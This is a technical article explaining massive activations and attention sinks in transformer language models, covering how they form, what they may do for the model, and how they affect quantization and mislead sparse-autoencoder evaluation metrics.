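# Massive activations and attention sinks in interpretability and efficiency engineering

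## What massive activations and attention sinks are

Massive activations and attention sinks are two patterns found in transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models. A massive activation is a single internal number hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in a text, that receives a large share of the model's attention regardless of which token it is. Both emerge during training without anyone designing them. They matter to interpretability researchers, who try to read a model's internal state, often for safety, and to engineers who try to run models faster and with less memory.

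### The parts of a transformer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries, which researchers call channels, dimensions or features.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B, and each layer holds an attention block and a feed-forward block. A block adds its output to the vector and leaves the rest in place. The running total for each token is the residual stream. If $H_i$ stands for the vectors that enter block $i$ and $F_i$ for what the block computes, then

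$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)).$$

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a huge value from an early block stays there until a later block cancels it. The blocks read a normalized copy of the stream, usually computed with RMSNorm. Leaving aside a learned scale for each channel, RMSNorm rescales a vector $h$ of $d$ channels to $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, so no entry can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude (64 in LLaMA2-7B), however large it was in the stream.

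Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head multiplies a token's normalized vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The head turns the scores into weights and outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

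The mask $M$ lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Softmax replaces each score $x_i$ with $e^{x_i}/\sum_j e^{x_j}$, so the weights are all positive and sum to one. A head therefore cannot give zero weight to everything. The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It expands the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size.

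Interpretability researchers study the residual stream with two tools, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something meaningful. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) use dictionaries with four times as many features as the model has channels, and allow 64 features to be active at once. A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that learns to predict some property from the activations. For example, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe to predict a patch's position in the image from its vector. The probe was right 41.7% of the time on ordinary patches.

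Quantization means storing numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes the most common 8-bit scheme, which multiplies a whole array by 127 divided by its largest magnitude and rounds the results to integers between −127 and 127. The KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, which a model reuses each time it generates a new token. This saves computation, but the cache grows with the text and can take up a lot of memory.

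### Massive activations

The name and the working definition come from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. An activation, in their usage, is one value in the residual stream. It counts as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state, meaning the vectors of all tokens at that layer. Their measurements for three models look like this:

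| Model | Four largest magnitudes | Median | Channels | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | Starting token; first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 50.5 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | Starting token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,014.5; 468 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | Starting token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-13B, the massive values clearly end at the drop from 781 to 51. The cutoff is less clear in LLaMA2-7B, where the fifth-largest value, 157, exceeds the threshold of 100 and is nearly 800 times the median, yet Sun and colleagues count at most four massive activations. They call the definition loose, and it is best treated as a rule of thumb. In the much larger LLaMA2-70B, they found values above 15,000.

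Massive activations occur in the same channels whatever the input, and their values are nearly constant. Across 100 text sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. In that model, they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and then shrink. The tokens that carry them vary by model. In GPT-2, MPT and LLaMA2-13B, only the starting token does. Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and Falcon-40B are more like Mixtral and also have them on delimiters and on words with little meaning of their own. Fine-tuning a model for chat mostly leaves their values and positions unchanged.

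The starting token's identity hardly matters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a separate group (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) put the tokens of a model's vocabulary in first position and counted how many developed massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did, and the share was above 98% in all seven models they tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts that seldom occur in the training data. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed LLaMA-3.2-1B strings of five random tokens. In one string, the first token was the Czech word "stejně", and only that token developed massive activations. The values in this small model reach about 400, which is low compared with those in the table.

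How general is all this? Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, applied the same threshold to a wider range of models and found a good deal of variety:

- OLMo-2 7B has no massive activations at all.
- Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models have them only when a beginning-of-sequence marker precedes the text.
- The Gemma 3 models produce values too large for float16, a common 16-bit number format that tops out near 65,500.
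- In Falcon-7B and two of the Gemma 3 models, massive activations also turn up on ordinary content words such as "polished" and "cold".

In several Gemma models, the values of massive activations climb from layer to layer without a plateau. In every model where Owen and colleagues found massive activations, there were few of them, and they occupied very few, fixed channels. Which tokens carry them and how steady they are across layers depend on the model, so claims about either should name the model.

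### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They averaged LLaMA2-7B's attention scores over 256 sentences and found that heads in the bottom two layers attend more to recent tokens, while heads in the layers above attend heavily to the initial token. The token's meaning does not explain this, because when they replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, the model attended to the line breaks instead. They attribute the pattern to softmax, which makes the weights sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant, so the surplus must go to some token. They argue that it goes to the initial tokens because nearly every later token can attend to them.

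*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink mainly by the mismatch between how much attention a token gets and how little information it carries. A token that gets a lot of attention is therefore not always a sink. A name that is central to a sentence's meaning, for example, may deserve a large share. By this definition, sinks also occur outside chatbots, including on the separator token in BERT (an older language model), on background patches in vision transformers, and on both text and image tokens in models that handle the two together.

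To compare models one needs a number. The usual one is the sink ratio of Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. Take a text of $T$ tokens and write $A^{l,h}_{i,k}$ for the weight that token $i$ gives to token $k$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The average weight that token $k$ receives from itself and everything after it is

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A^{l,h}_{i,k}.$$

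A head counts as having a sink at $k$ if this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The sink ratio is the share of all heads, over $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, that pass:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{\text{number of heads with } \alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon}{L \times H}.$$

Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$ and look mainly at the first token. A head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would give the first token an average of about 0.07, so the threshold is roughly four times an even share. On natural text the ratio is 77% for GPT2-XL, 92% for LLaMA2-7B, 97% for Mistral-7B and 99% for LLaMA3-8B. Strings of random tokens lower it to 75% in Mistral-7B and about 90% in the two LLaMA models. Sinks appear even in a model as small as Pythia-14M. However, repeating a single token 64 times brings the ratio to zero in the Mistral and LLaMA models, because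 every copy has the same internal state and the attention spreads among them.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a choice, and the ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, so only figures with the same $\epsilon$ and $T$ are comparable. The first-token version also misses sinks elsewhere, such as the one LLaMA2-7B forms on a period. Su and colleagues report another definition, which adds up all the attention a token receives and calls the token a sink if the sum exceeds the average by some large factor, such as 1,000. Since the attention weights from each token add up to one, the average is exactly one, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. A text of 64 tokens therefore cannot contain a sink if the factor is 1,000. Because of these differences in definition, two papers can report different results about whether the same model has sinks.

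### Four things that are easy to confuse

Sun and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B prompts such as "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The hidden state at a middle layer can be viewed as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each of the 4,096 channels. The massive activations are at most four isolated spikes, where the rows for "Summer" and the first period cross columns 1415 and 2533.

An outlier dimension, unlike a massive activation, is a channel with large values at nearly every token. Dettmers and colleagues, who were studying quantization, counted a channel as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six channels and affecting about 75% of positions. Using nearly the same criterion, Sun and colleagues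 found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them in a channel that carries massive activations. The terms are not used consistently, and Delisle and Tan describe massive activations as "outlier dimensions", so it is useful to check which of the two an author means.

The attention sink appears in the attention weights, a second grid with tokens along both sides and a separate version for every head. From layer 3 onwards, the columns for "Summer" and the first period take most of the weight. These two tokens also carry the spikes, which is why people often confuse the two phenomena. But the spikes can be made much smaller with little effect on the sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and, in one of them, added an extra normalization step to the output of each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while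 the sink ratio fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, or patches, and treats each one as a token. A few patches can have output vectors with unusually high norms, or lengths. In a photograph of a field, these might be squares of empty sky. Darcet and colleagues measured the norms in the largest DINOv2 model, an image model from Meta. Most were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% of patches exceeded 150. These patches closely resembled their neighbours, so they added little information about the image. A probe trained to predict a patch's position was right for only 22.8% of them, about half its success rate on ordinary patches. Only the three largest of the six model sizes had high-norm patches.

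A norm sums over all channels, so it can't show whether a large norm comes from one channel or hundreds. Sun and colleagues looked at individual values in two image models, CLIP and a smaller DINOv2, and found fewer than four enormous ones per image. These were in fixed channels, as in language models, but on patches that varied from image to image. A third model, MAE, had no massive activations, but its channel 927 was large on every token.

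### Why two fields care

The LLaMA2-7B figures show why massive activations cause problems for both quantization and interpretability. If an engineer quantized that hidden state to 8 bits with a single scale, 2,622 would become 127 and anything below about 10 would round to zero, leaving only the hundred or so largest numbers. Real systems use finer scales for this reason. If a researcher trains an SAE on the same vectors, the training loss squares each error, so a one percent error in reconstructing the 2,622 adds as much to the loss as replacing some 17,000 values of typical size with zero.

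Sun and colleagues ended their paper by presenting their findings as useful to people who compress models. They also suggested that a modified form of attention, which removed massive activations from a small GPT-2, might make attention maps easier to interpret. If the same few activations make a model harder both to interpret and to run efficiently, does work on one problem necessarily help with the other?

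## How the artifacts form and what they do for the model

How easily engineers can remove massive activations and attention sinks depends partly on whether the model needs them. If they are side effects of the design, removing them does little harm. If they serve a function, engineers have to replace them with something else that serves it. The fullest account of how they form comes from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, for which Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced both artifacts through existing Llama and Qwen models, then trained their own 7-billion-parameter models to test the account.

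### From spike to sink

LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. The first token's vector looks ordinary until block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, adds enormous values to a few channels. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call this a step-up block. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those channels, so the large values stay in the residual stream until block 62 cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 adds the large values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

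The step-up block reads a normalized input, so the amplification has to happen inside the block. In these models a feed-forward block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero. Where SiLU changes little, the block multiplies two linear functions of $h$, so its output grows with the square of the input. For an output channel $k$ that carries a spike,

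$$\mathrm{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is a number fixed by the block's weights, $s$ is a unit vector, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$. The last step holds because a normalized vector has length $\sqrt{d}$. A token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 gets 100 times the output of a token whose cosine is 0.05. In LLaMA2-7B, $\lambda_k$ is very large only for the spike channels, which share nearly the same $s$, so their values rise together in almost fixed proportions.

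The next attention block reads the spike through RMSNorm, and a worked example shows what that does. Take a vector of 4,096 channels with one value of 1,000, one of 500 and the other 4,094 at a magnitude of 1. Its length is

$$\sqrt{1000^2 + 500^2 + 4094} \approx 1120,$$

so RMSNorm multiplies every entry by $64/1120 \approx 0.057$. The two spikes become 57.15 and 28.57, and the other entries shrink to 0.057. In an ordinary token with every entry at magnitude 1, RMSNorm would have left those entries at 1. The two spike channels now account for 99.7% of the vector's squared length. Even if all 4,094 small entries changed sign, the new vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the old one. Almost everything that distinguished this token from another token with the same spikes has gone.

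The key that a head computes from this vector is close to 57.15 times one row of the head's key matrix plus 28.57 times another, whatever the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of such tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the other keys, so those heads attend to the sink. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values have smaller norms than those of other tokens. Because its keys are small, its high scores come from the angle between query and key, and because its values are small, the attention it receives adds little to the head's output.

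### What triggers the spike

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always one and the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this map turns the token's vector towards $s$, which would explain why over 98% of vocabulary items produce a spike in first position and rarely do so elsewhere. The items that don't spike in first position have embeddings close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them. Periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they get nearly the same treatment as a first token. The account also fits the repeated-token texts described earlier. If all the tokens a head can see are identical, their average value equals the first token's value, so the model processes every copy as it does the first token.

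Mao and colleagues dispute the formula's assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. They compared SiLU's input and output on first tokens in six models. A perfect match would give a cosine similarity and a length ratio of 1. LLaMA2-7B came close, at 0.97 and 0.81, but Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.23 and 0.16, and QwQ-32B scored 0.30 and 0.12. They concluded that only LLaMA2-7B roughly meets the assumption.

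They propose a simpler trigger, a single channel in the step-up block's input, which is channel 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. For the word "stejně" in first position, this channel held 8.8, while every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. To test the proposal, they fed the block random vectors. Moving the largest value into channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not. All six models have such a channel, although in three the value must be strongly negative.

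Mao and colleagues correct the claim that SiLU leaves the whole vector unchanged, but they confirm the squared growth. They prove that when one input channel takes a large value $x$, the block's output grows with $x^2$, because hidden units with a negative gate value drop out and the rest behave linearly. Their trigger is also more precise, since a single channel is a special case of a direction. They don't explain why training picks one channel over another.

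Chance seems to play a large part in which channels carry the spike. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed. The three largest channels on the sink token were different in every run. In the run they followed in detail, those channels were the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so.

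Older designs can produce the same result through a different mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) examines a model that adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. The first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations, and a constant in the queries of later heads aligns with the resulting key. Normally, tokens in the second half of a text give position 1 an average attention weight of 0.563. Replacing the vector for position 1 with the one for position 2 lowered this weight to 0.017, and setting the query constant to zero lowered it to 0.251. Erasing the first token's identity left it at 0.561. Many newer models have no query constant and still form sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit explains all sinks.

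### Training models with and without the artifacts

Studying finished models cannot show which design choices cause the artifacts, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one set of choices at a time. The table gives three measurements for each model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The sink ratio uses the same threshold and text length as before, but counts a sink on any token in the first half of the text.

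| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Conditional gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Conditional gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Conditional gate, one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
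| Unconditional gate per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Unconditional gate per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Gate set by position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Loss on positions 1–256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| Loss on positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss on positions 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

Pre-norm, the standard arrangement, normalizes only each block's input. Sandwich norm, mentioned earlier, also normalizes the output, which limits how much any block can add. A variant normalizes the attention block's input only for the queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, computed separately for each channel, so a large value in one channel cannot shrink the others. All three changes cut the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 41, while most of the sinks remained or even increased. Spikes are evidently one way to form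 sinks, and these models form sinks another way, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not identify.

The gates multiply the output of attention by learned factors. A conditional gate computes its factor from the token's current hidden state, whereas an unconditional gate uses a constant factor. Only conditional gates with a separate factor for each head or channel removed most of the sinks, and perplexity hardly changed.

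In the last three rows, the researchers scored the model's predictions at only some positions during training. When they left out short contexts, the sinks collapsed while the largest activation rose as high as 38,470, so spikes can grow without sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks help a head ignore distant text and concentrate on nearby words. That inference needs some caution because they measured every sink ratio on 64 tokens, and the models trained without short contexts had never trained on predictions at such early positions.

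The squared growth in the step-by-step account makes spikes larger and more sudden, but models can build them up gradually without it. In one run, a model whose feed-forward blocks were plain linear layers still had a largest activation of 688 and a sink ratio of 58.9%, though its perplexity rose to 12.5. Shrinking each head from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the sink ratio to 4.1%, which fits the idea that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the other keys.

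The size of the spike matters little. Without weight decay, a training rule that steadily pulls weights towards zero, the largest activation reached 12,275, yet the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. Extra size brings no benefit because, as in the worked example, doubling both spikes would raise the larger normalized value only from 57.15 to 57.22. McClendon and colleagues found in a 51-million-parameter model that the peak size varies roughly with the inverse square root of the decay setting, so a quarter of the decay gives about twice the peak.

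### What sinks and spikes might do

The oldest explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head must place surplus attention on some token. A sink with a short value vector can take that attention while adding almost nothing to the head's output. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a clear case in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head is in effect switched off, because it attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker, whose value vector is the shortest in the text they plot.

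Sun, Canziani and colleagues extend this to partial switching. If a head gives 90% of its weight to a sink whose value is close to zero, the other tokens share the remaining 10% and the output shrinks. The head can set that percentage separately for each token, as a gate would. This explains why conditional gates replace sinks in their experiments but constant gates do not. It is the best-supported explanation because the sinks mostly disappeared when the researchers supplied the supposed function directly.

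Barbero and colleagues see a wider purpose. Each attention layer blends information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors may become too alike to be useful. They call this over-mixing. To measure it, they ask how much the final vector of token $j$ changes when the input vector of token $i$ changes slightly, and they prove a limit:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}.$$

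The constant $C$ limits how much a layer can stretch its input. Each $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight on one step of a path from $i$ to $j$, summed over heads, with an extra term when the path stays on the same token. Attention weight that goes to a sink leaves less for the other paths, so a change in one token spreads less. More layers and longer texts create more paths, so the theory predicts more sinks in larger models and models trained on longer texts.

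As predicted, the sink ratio rises with model size in the Llama 3.1 family. With a strict threshold of 0.8, it is 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues found that changing "greatest" to "best" in Gemma 7B's input disturbed the other tokens much more without the beginning-of-sequence marker. But removing the marker may do more than take away a sink. In one of their own small models, trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model with such a large increase in loss is malfunctioning generally, and extra mixing could be a symptom of that.

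Evidence conflicts on whether longer texts produce more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with 128-token texts and many more with longer ones. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the sink ratio stayed between 42% and 46% as the maximum text length rose from 256 to 4,096 tokens. The larger models were also trained on 20 times as much text, which could account for the difference.

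*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes a separate function for massive activations, which the work above does not provide. It argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink. Its main evidence is an intervention in which the researchers completely suppressed the massive activations. Sinks returned once the researchers also deleted the sink token's value vector. On this view, massive activations let other tokens attend to the sink without taking in its content.

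*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by Alibaba's Qwen team, offers the most general explanation, called outlier-driven rescaling. When one input to a normalization is very large, the other outputs become smaller. The large input is the sink's score in softmax and a large channel's activation in RMSNorm. In the worked example, two spikes shrank the other 4,094 entries about 17-fold.

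They focus mainly on outlier dimensions, which they call residual sinks. These remain even in models without massive activations. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models include learned sinks, which are trainable numbers in the softmax denominator that let a head attend to no token. They have residual sinks but no massive activations. Both can also occur in the same channel. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, channel 1423 carries a massive activation on the first token and is unusually large on most other tokens.

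If a residual sink only rescales, the model should discard the channel's own content, and Qiu and colleagues found that it does. RMSNorm's learned scale is near 1 for most channels, but for one residual sink it was as low as 0.004. They then tested whether a 2-billion-parameter model needs large values by capping its activations. Training failed with a cap of 100 and ended slightly worse with a cap of 1,000. With gated attention, the model trained even with a cap of 10, with a small increase in loss. A further gate after every RMSNorm lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why a network needs this rescaling.

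Another proposal is that massive activations damp gradients during training. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients, or error signals, accumulate on it. RMSNorm divides the gradient passing back through it by the root-mean-square size of the token's vector, so a larger vector receives a smaller gradient. Building on this idea, which they credit to Chen and colleagues (2026), McClendon and colleagues removed large channels one at a time and found that gradient multiplied by vector size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest channel changed the vector's size by only about 5%, so in their small model any damping comes from all the large channels together rather than from one exceptional value. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) adds that gates on the attention output also reduce the gradient reaching the sink, which may partly explain why the gates shrink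 spikes.

### Compression valleys

Massive activations also change the geometry of a whole text's vectors. Researchers had noticed that in the middle layers these vectors seem to collapse onto a few directions and then spread out again, a pattern called a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one huge token is enough to cause it. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with it. The share of total squared length that lies along the single strongest direction is then at least

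$$\frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}.$$

If the first token is the vector from the worked example and the next 99 are ordinary tokens of length 64, at least 76% of the total lies along one direction, even if no other token has a component in that direction.

The team tested the link by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in LLaMA3-8B. The spike, the compression and the sinks disappeared. In Pythia-410M, similar deletions removed the compression but left the sinks. The researchers suggest that a model mixes information in its early layers, compresses it in the middle and refines it near the end. They point out that simple classifiers work best on layers between 25% and 75% of the way through, while next-word prediction keeps improving to the last layer. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it covers a set of vectors that includes the giant one and so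 does not imply that the ordinary tokens' vectors have lost any information.

### Removable artifact or functional need?

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) uses a new design to test whether massive activations exist because the residual stream normally serves as both a scratchpad and the place from which the model reads its answer. If so, a separate stream for the answer should make them unnecessary. Vemula built models with a scratch stream, which layers can overwrite, and a protected stream, to which they can only add and from which the model makes its prediction.

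The outlier also appeared in the protected stream. In models of 290 million parameters, the stream's largest channel was on average 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard model. That channel was 3.4 times as large on the first token as across all tokens, and a stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised the first-token ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that an outlier's size is easy to reduce but its structure returns, which supports the view that the model needs the outlier for some function.

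The test does not fully support this conclusion. In the standard model, the largest channel was about as large on the first token as elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01), so it was an outlier dimension and not a massive activation. The protected stream also receives its content from the scratch stream, through a map that copies exactly at the start of training. Since the scratch stream has an outlier in the same channel, the model may have copied it across. The design also keeps softmax and RMSNorm, which are the causes in most other explanations. Vemula trained one model per configuration and acknowledges that all of them are small.

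In LLaMA-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues forced a gating channel of the first token, channel 894, from 8.8 to a strongly negative value. The massive activations vanished, and the first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46. In this trained model, the spike therefore accounts for about half of the attention the first token receives in that layer. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that whether spikes cause sinks depends on the architecture.

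The results conflict most sharply over DynamicTanh. In the 7-billion-parameter runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, it suppressed spikes without raising perplexity. When Qiu and colleagues tried it, training failed at their usual learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At 0.0005, the highest rate that worked, the final loss was 2.216 (a perplexity of 9.2), compared with 1.964 (7.1) for their baseline, which trained at 0.0043. Learning rates may explain much of the conflict, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained at only 0.0003. Large activations may therefore matter mainly because they let a model train stably with bigger updates, a benefit that a comparison at a low learning rate would miss.

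Models seem to need the control that the spike provides, but not the spike itself. Adding a gate that responds to the input removes most sinks and spikes, and the models predict text about as well as before. Capping the values without a substitute harms the models. Vemula also cites a proof by Ran-Milo that softmax transformers must form sinks to solve certain tasks in which a head acts only after a trigger, much as the apostrophe head does.

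These remedies apply to models that have not been trained yet. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues showed that setting just the few largest activations to zero can make a trained model collapse. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) notes a later finding that this does not happen in every model. Anyone interpreting an existing model usually has to work with the spikes in place.

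## How massive activations mislead sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on an existing model has to reconstruct the model's massive activations along with everything else. These activations are easy to reconstruct and so large that they dominate the scores researchers use to judge SAEs. An SAE can therefore score almost perfectly while missing much of what distinguishes one token from another.

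### How researchers train and score SAEs

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature activation by a fixed direction and adds up the results:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

The directions $d_j$ usually have length 1. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ while keeping the number of active features small. Early SAEs kept that number small with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the feature activations to the loss. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations. JumpReLU SAEs set any activation below a learned threshold to zero. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024), Google DeepMind's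 collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses the JumpReLU design.

Researchers usually want to know how faithful the reconstruction is and which features matter most. The usual measure of faithfulness is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the total variance of the activations:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

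where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Variance explained is one minus this number. To measure a feature's importance, researchers run the model on the SAE's reconstruction, set that one feature to zero and record how much worse the model predicts the next token. This is ablation damage. They use such rankings to decide which features to study when they trace how a model computes something. Lieberum and colleagues noted in 2024 that the field had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

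### A score that hides errors

Massive activations put most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the earlier example of one giant vector among 100 tokens, PC1 accounts for about 75% of the variance.

Let $v_1$ be the unit vector along PC1 and $w_1$ its share of the variance. Any error vector splits into a part along $v_1$ and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up. Dividing by the total variance gives

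$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

The last term refers to content variance, the variance left after removing PC1. Suppose $w_1 = 0.99$ and the SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly but misses 30% of the content variance. The unexplained fraction of the total variance is then $0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 0.30 = 0.003$, so the SAE explains 99.7% of the total variance.

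Delisle and Tan measured how much this happens in ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of each model, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. For most models they trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The table covers nine of the models, and its last two columns give the share of features that recur with a different seed.

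| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Content variance missed | All features that recur | Top 50 that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
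| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 98.97% | 14.9% | 49.0% | 13.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 58.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 58.1% | 92.0% |

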